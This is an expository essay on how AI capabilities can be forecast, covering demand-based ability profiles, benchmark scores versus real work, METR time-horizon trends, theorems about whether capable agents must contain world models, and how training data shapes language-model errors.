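The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Zhou and colleagues observe that we can't use this average to predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, even if we know the question is very easy or very hard.

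Suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions. One gets the 80 easiest right and the 20 hardest wrong. The other has an 80% chance of getting each question right, however hard it is. The first model will fail the hardest question, while the second will probably get it right. From the 80% score alone, we can predict that each model will get about 80 questions right on a similar test, but not how either will do on a test with only hard questions.

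Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. For example, a question might require predicting where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was out. It could be rated 4 for modelling minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

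The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with those agreed by a panel of five people. The ratings showed that benchmarks often don't measure what their designers intended. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

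The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 language models and worked out an ability profile for each. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they selected the questions whose demand for natural science was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this was 4.3.

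An ability measured this way depends less on the choice of questions than an average score does. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. If we repeated the 699 hardest of them 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

We can forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly by comparing the model's profile with the question's demands. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

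### How well the demand scales predict

For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to estimate that model's chance of success on a question. The program used the question's 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with a program that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small language model they trained to read the question and forecast the result.

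They measured the forecasts' accuracy with AUROC, which does not depend on how often the model succeeds overall. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Someone who knows only the model's average has to give every question the same probability, so they also score 0.5. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

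| Questions to forecast | Demand levels | Summary of words | Trained language model | Average score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the forecaster | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predict success no better than the trained language model, though they need only four seconds of training on a laptop instead of 300 hours on a specialised chip. They predict better on unfamiliar tasks, because a forecaster that relies on words may learn that questions mentioning molecules are hard, which doesn't help on a benchmark about law. Their probabilities were also more realistic, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives.

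This is good evidence that we can predict how a model will do on new tasks from its behaviour alone, though the new tasks were still written questions and the forecasts got worse, mostly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On new benchmarks, the forecast score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. o1 already answered 84% of all the questions correctly, and today's models are much stronger, so telling them apart would take harder questions.

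Bean and colleagues used 16 of the scales to predict a model's score on a collection of six benchmarks from 0.25% of the questions. They rated every question's demands, chose a varied sample, and tested the model on it. Their forecasts differed from the full score by 3.2 percentage points on average. Earlier methods chose the sample by looking at which questions previous models had failed, so someone first had to run many models on the whole collection, over 300 in one case. Those methods also assume that new models will fail the same questions as old ones.

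### Are demand scales still purely behavioural?

A model's level on each scale depends only on its results, as with the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework. This is true even of scales such as reasoning, attention and abstraction, whose names sound like descriptions of a model's internal structure. Zhou and colleagues have added a theory of what tasks demand, but it doesn't explain how models work.

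The scale for unusual questions is a partial exception, because it brings a little information about how the systems were made into the forecasts. It rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. This matters because language models learn from such material and may have memorised the answer. We would have no reason to include the scale for a system never trained on text.

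The other scales rely on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Early language models often miscounted the letters in a word, a task that a child could do and that a rubric would rate as very easy. Someone who knew that these models read text in chunks of several letters would have had reason to expect the mistake. Researchers could add a scale for spelling, but only after they had seen a model fail.

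Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations of success and failure as causal. If a model with a reasoning ability of 2 fails a question that demands 4, they attribute the failure to insufficient reasoning ability. That explanation is informative because they measured the ability on other questions, but it doesn't identify what is missing inside the model or what its developers should change. They can ask what would happen if the ability rose to 4, but they can't use the method to find out whether doubling the training data would raise it. We also can't use the method on a model that nobody has built, because a model has to answer the questions before it has a profile.

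### When benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026 it compared models' scores on the index with their performance on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Fable averaged 82% on the tasks and Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

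*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the previous versions of the two models both averaged 65% in an earlier round. Their index scores were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. A forecast of the gap between the two companies' models based on the index would have been about right in October but off by 17 points in November.

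Two models can get similar index scores by being good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The overall index ranks GPT-6 Astra higher, so someone choosing a model for programming would want to see the software engineering scores too.

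Hong and colleagues say that performance on benchmarks differs from performance in real work partly because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to use tools and find out the context for itself.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the models differently in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, another test of professional work, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they judged it bad at software engineering. So Epoch's result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. Employers learn more from a test that resembles the job, and a law firm would likewise learn more by trying both models on its own cases than from average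 scores on either test.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) criticises intelligence tests more broadly. It compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The models that did best on the puzzles were often not the ones people preferred. High puzzle scores also didn't reliably go with success at answering science questions, extracting names from text or solving programming problems.

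Range restriction could account for part of this, as it does in hiring, if the models they compared were all fairly strong. People may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and nobody would expect grid puzzles to predict that. But developers present high scores on these puzzles as a sign of general intelligence, and Dhar and colleagues are right that the scores don't guarantee much about how a model will do on everyday tasks.

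Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring generality instead, by averaging a model's performance over a broad range of tasks and recording how its success declines as the tasks get harder. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but with a sample of realistic tasks in place of all computable environments. They support the approach by proving that learning from *n* tasks instead of one tightens an upper limit on future errors by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks make the limit about ten times tighter. But the theorem assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution, so this is another case of predicting performance on similar tasks.

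### Forecasting models that nobody has built

Progress is hard to extrapolate from benchmark percentages, because going from 80% to 90% might take a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on the questions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a short time and fail on those that take longer. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model would complete half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes. The horizon only covers tasks like METR's, so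 it doesn't show that the model can do half of everything that takes a person five hours.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

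A trend like this in a behavioural measure lets us forecast the abilities of models that don't exist yet, without any theory of how they will work. Similarly, if a driving school's pass rate has risen by two points a year for a decade, we can make a reasonable forecast for pupils who haven't enrolled.

The forecasts have been rough but useful. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low. By November the best horizon was 27 hours, within her original range, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

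Longer forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate, which has changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Extrapolating from there at the historical rate would have given about seven and a half hours for November 2026, less than a third of the actual figure. Starting from 27 hours, a one-year forecast is about 90 hours at the historical rate and about 270 at the latest rate.

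The rate is fairly insensitive to how METR measures difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that was proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the doubling time. For example, METR might have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

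Measuring the horizons is also getting harder. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few were hard enough that the best models would reliably fail. For the model with a horizon of about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but someone has to spend days on each one to time it.

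The trend may not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding each correct answer, but good judgement is harder to reward. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

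Even for software, the trend will last only as long as whatever is driving it, and we can't identify that from the horizons alone. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes some of the recent speed to growth in reinforcement learning, and expects progress to slow once this takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without buying more chips. A second tenfold increase would take all of its computing power, and any growth after that would require more data centres. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them.

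Forecasters who expect either change rely on facts about how companies train models. So do those who use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The trend in time horizons describes the best models of each period, whatever their design, so a company can't use it to predict how its next model would perform with half the computer code removed from its training data.

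## Does general success require any particular internal structure?

Many methods can produce the same score, but they may all have something in common. If no system could do well at enough tasks without a world model, for example, we could infer part of the structure of any system that did, including systems not yet built. Researchers have been trying to prove claims of this kind since at least 1970.

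### What the good regulator theorem proves

The most famous attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that controls an outcome despite disturbances, such as a hunter who allows for the wind when shooting at a pheasant. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

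Suppose a heating controller knows whether the day is cold, mild or hot, and each is equally likely. It keeps the room at 20°C on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heating. Without heating, the room falls to 10°C. The room is then at 20°C five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the controller always turned on the heating on cold days, the entropy would be zero. More generally, a regulator that randomises between two outcomes can always lower the entropy by choosing only the more likely one.

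Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two radiators that heat the room equally well can be just as good, but they call this unnecessary complexity. They call the simplest kind a model of the system because we could work out its responses from the system's states. They concluded that the brain must form models of its environment, and hoped the theorem would be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

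Most people mean much more by a model than a fixed response to each state, which a device could give by merely repeating the state back. The regulator also doesn't have to achieve anything useful. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which is a good regulator in this sense because the outcome is very predictable. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, whereas an ordinary thermostat measures only the room's temperature, not the weather outside.

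### How an uncertain future can force an agent to keep a model

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proved a stronger result in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator receives information in two stages. It can keep only a summary of the first, and the second determines which task it has to perform.

Suppose you read a detailed weather forecast, write a short note and throw the forecast away. Later, a friend offers you a bet on whether it will rain. If she always offers even odds, your note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If she might offer any odds, it has to record the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there are odds at which you should accept the bet in one case and refuse it in the other. If she might offer bets on any aspect of the weather, it needs a probability for every kind of weather. Wentworth proves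 that the shortest note that always lets you bet as well as you could with the full forecast contains exactly these probabilities.

This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the proof needs strong conditions. The regulator has to perform perfectly and store no more than necessary, and the possible tasks have to be varied enough for every difference in probability to matter. Without the storage condition, you could keep the whole forecast and work out nothing until your friend offered a bet.

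Another recent version covers more systems but supports a weaker conclusion. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This applies even to simple artificial creatures that seem to have no model. But if every successful regulator has beliefs in this sense, learning that a particular one has them doesn't help us work out its mechanism.

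### Selection theorems and the agent structure problem

Later in 2021, Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to find more results like his own. A selection theorem identifies features that natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour in agents across a broad class of environments. The features might be an agent's parts, the connections between them, or how the parts correspond to neurons or code.

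Some of the best-known examples are coherence theorems. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with her original drink, three pence poorer. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can never lose out in this way acts as if it had a utility function, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This doesn't show that the agent stores the function anywhere inside it. johnswentworth therefore asks, "Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like internal architecture?" Researchers call this the agent structure problem.

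Without further assumptions, general success doesn't require any particular internal structure, because a large enough lookup table, like the one in Block's conversation machine, could list everything an agent would do. A theorem showing that structure is required would need an extra assumption, such as limited memory. A reader who posts as DragonGod was enthusiastic about the proposal but had two reservations. First, coherence theorems assume that preferences are complete and never change, which isn't true of people. Second, systems such as language models may not be agents in the relevant sense, so theorems about agents may not apply to them.

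### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because an agent can look at the world instead of consulting a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this can't be true of agents that succeed at a wide enough range of long tasks.

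In their set-up, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action has a fixed probability of moving it from one state to another. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent is again just a policy, but its inputs are a goal and the history so far. A goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

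The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The limit applies to every goal up to depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small selection of them.

A robot that sometimes skids on a ramp shows how the proof works. On each try, it reaches the top with probability P. It meets its goal if it presses a left button and then reaches the top at most *r* times in ten tries, or if it presses a right button and then reaches the top more than *r* times in ten tries. It has to press a button before its first try, so it should choose the one whose result is more likely. The table shows its options if P is 0.7.

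| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* | Button if δ = 0 | Button if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7, so we can infer that P is about 0.7. A robot with a δ of 0.5 may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, but not when one is more than twice the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so we would estimate that P is between 0.6 and 0.8, without having to watch the robot use the ramp. By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, we can recover a complete world model from the robot's choices.

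Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |
| 0.001 | 8,001 | 0 | 0.0005 |

Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one must have an accurate world model if it can do so on deep enough goals. For rare events, guaranteeing accuracy takes much deeper goals. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the possible error of 0.0045 at depth 101 is more than four times the true probability, so an agent could perform perfectly at that depth while treating the event as impossible. Reducing the error to half the true probability would require goals with a depth of about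 8,000.

The theorem also limits what anyone can build, as Carnot's law does for heat engines. Suppose a robot has no built-in knowledge of ramps and has tried this one 100 times. If P is 0.5, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.05. A robot with no failures at depth 10,001 would need an error below about 0.007, so no design could reliably reach that standard from 100 tries. Richens and colleagues conclude that developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model by leaving the model out of the design.

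### When does an agent need no world model?

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a model of its environment. If a robot only has to be at the top of a ramp one step from now, it must know which action is most likely to get it there, but not whether the chance is 30% or 90%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals reveals nothing about the probabilities. This also explains why they criticize the good regulator theorem for counting a regulator as a model even if it responds to every state in the same way.

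They tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random actions, and agents with more training could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered world models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the rate the theorem gives for more reliable agents. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in a small environment.

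Real environments are much larger. One described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, too many for anyone to ask about every transition. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a robot that falls off a cliff may never return. It also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed, that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and that the agent never chooses at random.

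### Dropping some of the assumptions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a button will succeed half of the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot, so its δ on these goals is at most 0.5 even if it knows nothing about P. The limit of 0.10 in the table applies at a δ of 0.5 only because Richens and colleagues exclude coin-tossing. Cifuentes proves that randomising agents must also have a world model if δ is below 0.5, though the recovered model may be less accurate. With a P of 0.5, 100 tries and a δ of 0.4, the error is at most about 0.12.

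For agents that never randomise, Cifuentes also found simpler questions that reveal more. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on succeeding at a single try, but would rather bet on the single success than on eight failures in a row. These two choices alone show that P must be between about 0.19 and 0.20.

The result for agents that can't see the full state of their environment holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. A blindfolded robot could press the correct button and then move at random until it had tried the ramp ten times. It might achieve its goal without ever finding out, and it would need to know only P. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the real probabilities. The result might also fail if agents had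 to be quick, since moving at random would no longer be the best plan.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead considers an agent that bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. The agent has to do well only on average, which is closer to how people test real systems, since a benchmark score is an average.

Nayebi's theorem about memory shows why some internal distinctions are unavoidable. Suppose a robot enters a room from the north or the south, equally often, and the room looks the same either way. The next door has a 90% chance of leading to its charger if the robot came from the north, and a 10% chance if it came from the south. If the robot bets on whether the door leads to the charger, it can win 90% of the time by remembering which way it came. Without that memory it can't tell the two cases apart, so it wins only half of its bets on average.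 A robot that wins nearly 90% must therefore have kept this information somewhere.

We have to vary the odds to recover an agent's probabilities from its bets, as with your friend's bets on rain. At even odds, an agent makes the same choice whether it thinks an event is 60% or 90% likely. Nayebi proves that if we test a perfect agent at ten different odds, we can recover its probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by 1% on average, the typical error is at most 0.15.

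What an agent must know therefore depends on the tasks. If no task requires the robot to tell north from south, it can score perfectly without remembering. Even a proof of internal structure covers only the distinctions that mattered in tasks we already know the agent can do, and new tasks might depend heavily on others, such as the difference between the north and south doors.

Even a perfect world model of this kind may not be enough if the environment changes. Richens and colleagues note that its probabilities don't generally reveal which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. An agent might know that the ramp is icy whenever a nearby thermometer reads below zero, and use this to achieve every goal. If someone warmed the thermometer with a match, the agent might wrongly expect the ice to melt. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of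 this sort must have learned what causes what.

### Can a world model exist without being a part?

Richens and colleagues prove that the information in a world model is present in the agent's policy. We can work it out from the policy, just as we can work out a train's average speed from a timetable and a map that don't list any speeds. They don't prove that the agent has a separate component containing this information, or that it uses the information to plan. Two agents with the same policy yield the same world model, even if one plans and the other looks up every action in an enormous table.

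The theorem therefore shows that behaviour can reveal something about what is inside a system, but it doesn't solve the agent structure problem. A structural definition that requires only a world model, in the sense of recoverable information, would include the lookup table. Showing that a system meets a definition that requires planning would take other evidence. In a comment on his own theorem, Wentworth wrote that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system, not just its input and output.

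Both robots would have given the same answers to our questions about the buttons, but the difference between them matters when someone changes the system, as it did for the multiplication table and the long-multiplication program. If a robot plans with a single stored estimate for the ramp, correcting that estimate should improve every plan that involves the ramp. In a robot that looks up its actions in a table, correcting one entry changes only that action.

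Some of Nayebi's results sound more structural. One, about "informational modularity", requires only that the agent's memory contain enough information for each group of tasks, not that it store the information for each group separately. Another is that two agents that do well on the same bets, and remember nothing they don't need, must remember the same distinctions. Nayebi suggests this may help explain why neural networks and brains often come to represent things in similar ways. This is plausible, though real brains and networks probably remember a lot they don't need.

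Researchers can also look for world models directly by training a second program, called a probe, to read information from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that their method works without access to the network's internals, and that the same procedure applies to every agent that meets their conditions. But their method can miss knowledge that a probe might find. A robot that knew the ramp perfectly but was bad at planning might fail at most goals, and we would learn little from its choices about what it knew.

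### Can we tell what an agent is trying to do?

Richens and colleagues tell the agent its goal before each question. We can recover an agent's world model from its goal and policy, and we can often infer its goal from its world model and policy, though we may have to watch it in several environments. If we know only what the agent did, many explanations fit. A mouse that turns left in a maze may want cheese and expect it on the left, or may dislike cheese and expect it on the right.

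An agent can use the same world model to pursue different goals. A chess player who wants to lose needs to understand the game just as well as one who wants to win. So even if we prove that every highly capable agent has an accurate world model, we can't infer from this what such an agent will do when nobody gives it a goal, which matters for judging the risks it poses.

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. One measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, is based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze where the cheese has been replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Because every route leads to the same result, a mouse that wants to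 reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. Another approach, by Everitt and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by measuring first what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability.

Specifying the goal is a deeper problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. Having more than one agent also makes it harder to calculate what each should do. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

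Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves these problems. Multiple realisability makes it hard to know what to look for, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

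A test of whether probes can detect goals used up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Probes trained to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did no better than chance.

The probes' failure is weak evidence that the weights don't contain the information. We could probably tell which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both, and its answers depend only on its weights and the examples. If so, the weights contained the information, but not in a form these probes could read. If running the networks didn't help either, because the two tasks had almost the same solution, then the probes had nothing to detect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe may partly explain the failure.

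Their argument conflicts with the world-model theorem less than it seems to. Richens and colleagues state each goal in a formal language, which makes clear what counts as achieving it, and they recover facts about the environment rather than the agent's goals. Both papers also give reason to doubt that a mechanism will be easy to find just because a system behaves as if it has one. The larger difference is over how much studying a system's internals can be expected to reveal. Richens and colleagues take their theorem as support for that work, since a capable agent's world model must be somewhere in its internal activity.

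Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't always identify a single correct description of a goal. But we can rule out many descriptions by varying the environment, and we may not need to choose between the rest. If cheese is the only food in the maze, we can predict which way a hungry mouse will turn without knowing whether it wants cheese in particular or just something to eat. We would need to know which it wants if someone put apple at the other end.

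## What has been predicted from architecture, data and training?

We can also reason in the opposite direction, from how a system came about to what it will do. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, stores thousands of seeds in the ground each year and has to find them months later. Scrub jays rely on stored seeds much less. From this alone, we would expect nutcrackers to remember places better, and experiments show that they do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models.

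Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues argued that a model would therefore favor likely text even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A coded message has only one correct decoding, even if the decoded text is unlikely.

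### Why an unlikely answer should be harder

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to the product of two terms:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well the answer fits the cipher, and the second how common the answer is as a piece of text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. But neural networks rarely learn perfectly. Suppose a coded name fits "Annathon" 50 times better than "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common. The model will then give "Annabeth" 20 times the probability of "Annathon". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrongly answered "Annabeth".

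McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, because they would have seen fewer examples in training. When GPT-4 decoded messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. The table shows its results on common and rare versions of several tasks.

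| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculating a formula | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

Sorting numbers is a useful check on whether a task's frequency in training data predicts a model's accuracy. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both orders, scoring 82% and 80%.

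We would not have made these predictions by thinking about people. Anyone who can decode a shift of 3 can decode a shift of 2, so we would probably expect a test of the shift of 3 to cover both. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly, so it was not simply unable to identify individual letters.

The theory predicts only which of two tasks will be harder, not how often a model will succeed at either. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the web because people use it to hide spoilers. And it doesn't describe any mechanism inside the network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the theory as a computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve.

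### Did the prediction survive reasoning models?

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than earlier models, but that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter.

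o1 sometimes generated more text for the rare version of a task even when its accuracy was nearly the same as on the common version. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it generated far more text when using second letters.

McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theory, since OpenAI trained o1 to reason but probably also to predict text. This is reasonable, but the theory becomes less precise when training has several goals. If o1 had shown no sensitivity to probability, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training. To forecast the size of the effect, they would need to know how the two kinds of training combine.

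They also suggested that a reasoning model might reject a correct line of thought because it leads to an implausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which decoded a shift cipher but repeatedly doubted the answer because it made no sense in English. The model failed to encode a message, a task whose correct answer always looks like nonsense. These were single queries, so they illustrate the idea more than test it. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models often got names wrong on some harder ciphers, as we might expect, since names are hard to guess from context.

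All these models are now old. A model that can write and run a short program can decode every shift equally well, because the program works the same way however likely the answer is. McCoy and colleagues suggested this remedy.

### How many steps fit into one pass?

A model's architecture can also limit what it can do, whatever its training data. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once and can use only the results of the layer below. A transformer with four layers therefore has four rounds in which one result can build on another, however long the question is.

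Given a row of five different cups and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, most people would work out where the cups end up by following the instructions one at a time. A team could work faster, because any two consecutive rearrangements amount to a single one. Its members could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions would take three rounds, and about 1,000 would take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a method like this will need more rounds than a fixed number of layers provides once the list is long enough.

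Tracking a dial's position is easier. If each instruction turns the dial by some number of places, the final position depends only on the total of the turns, not on their order, so a network can add up any number of turns in a few rounds.

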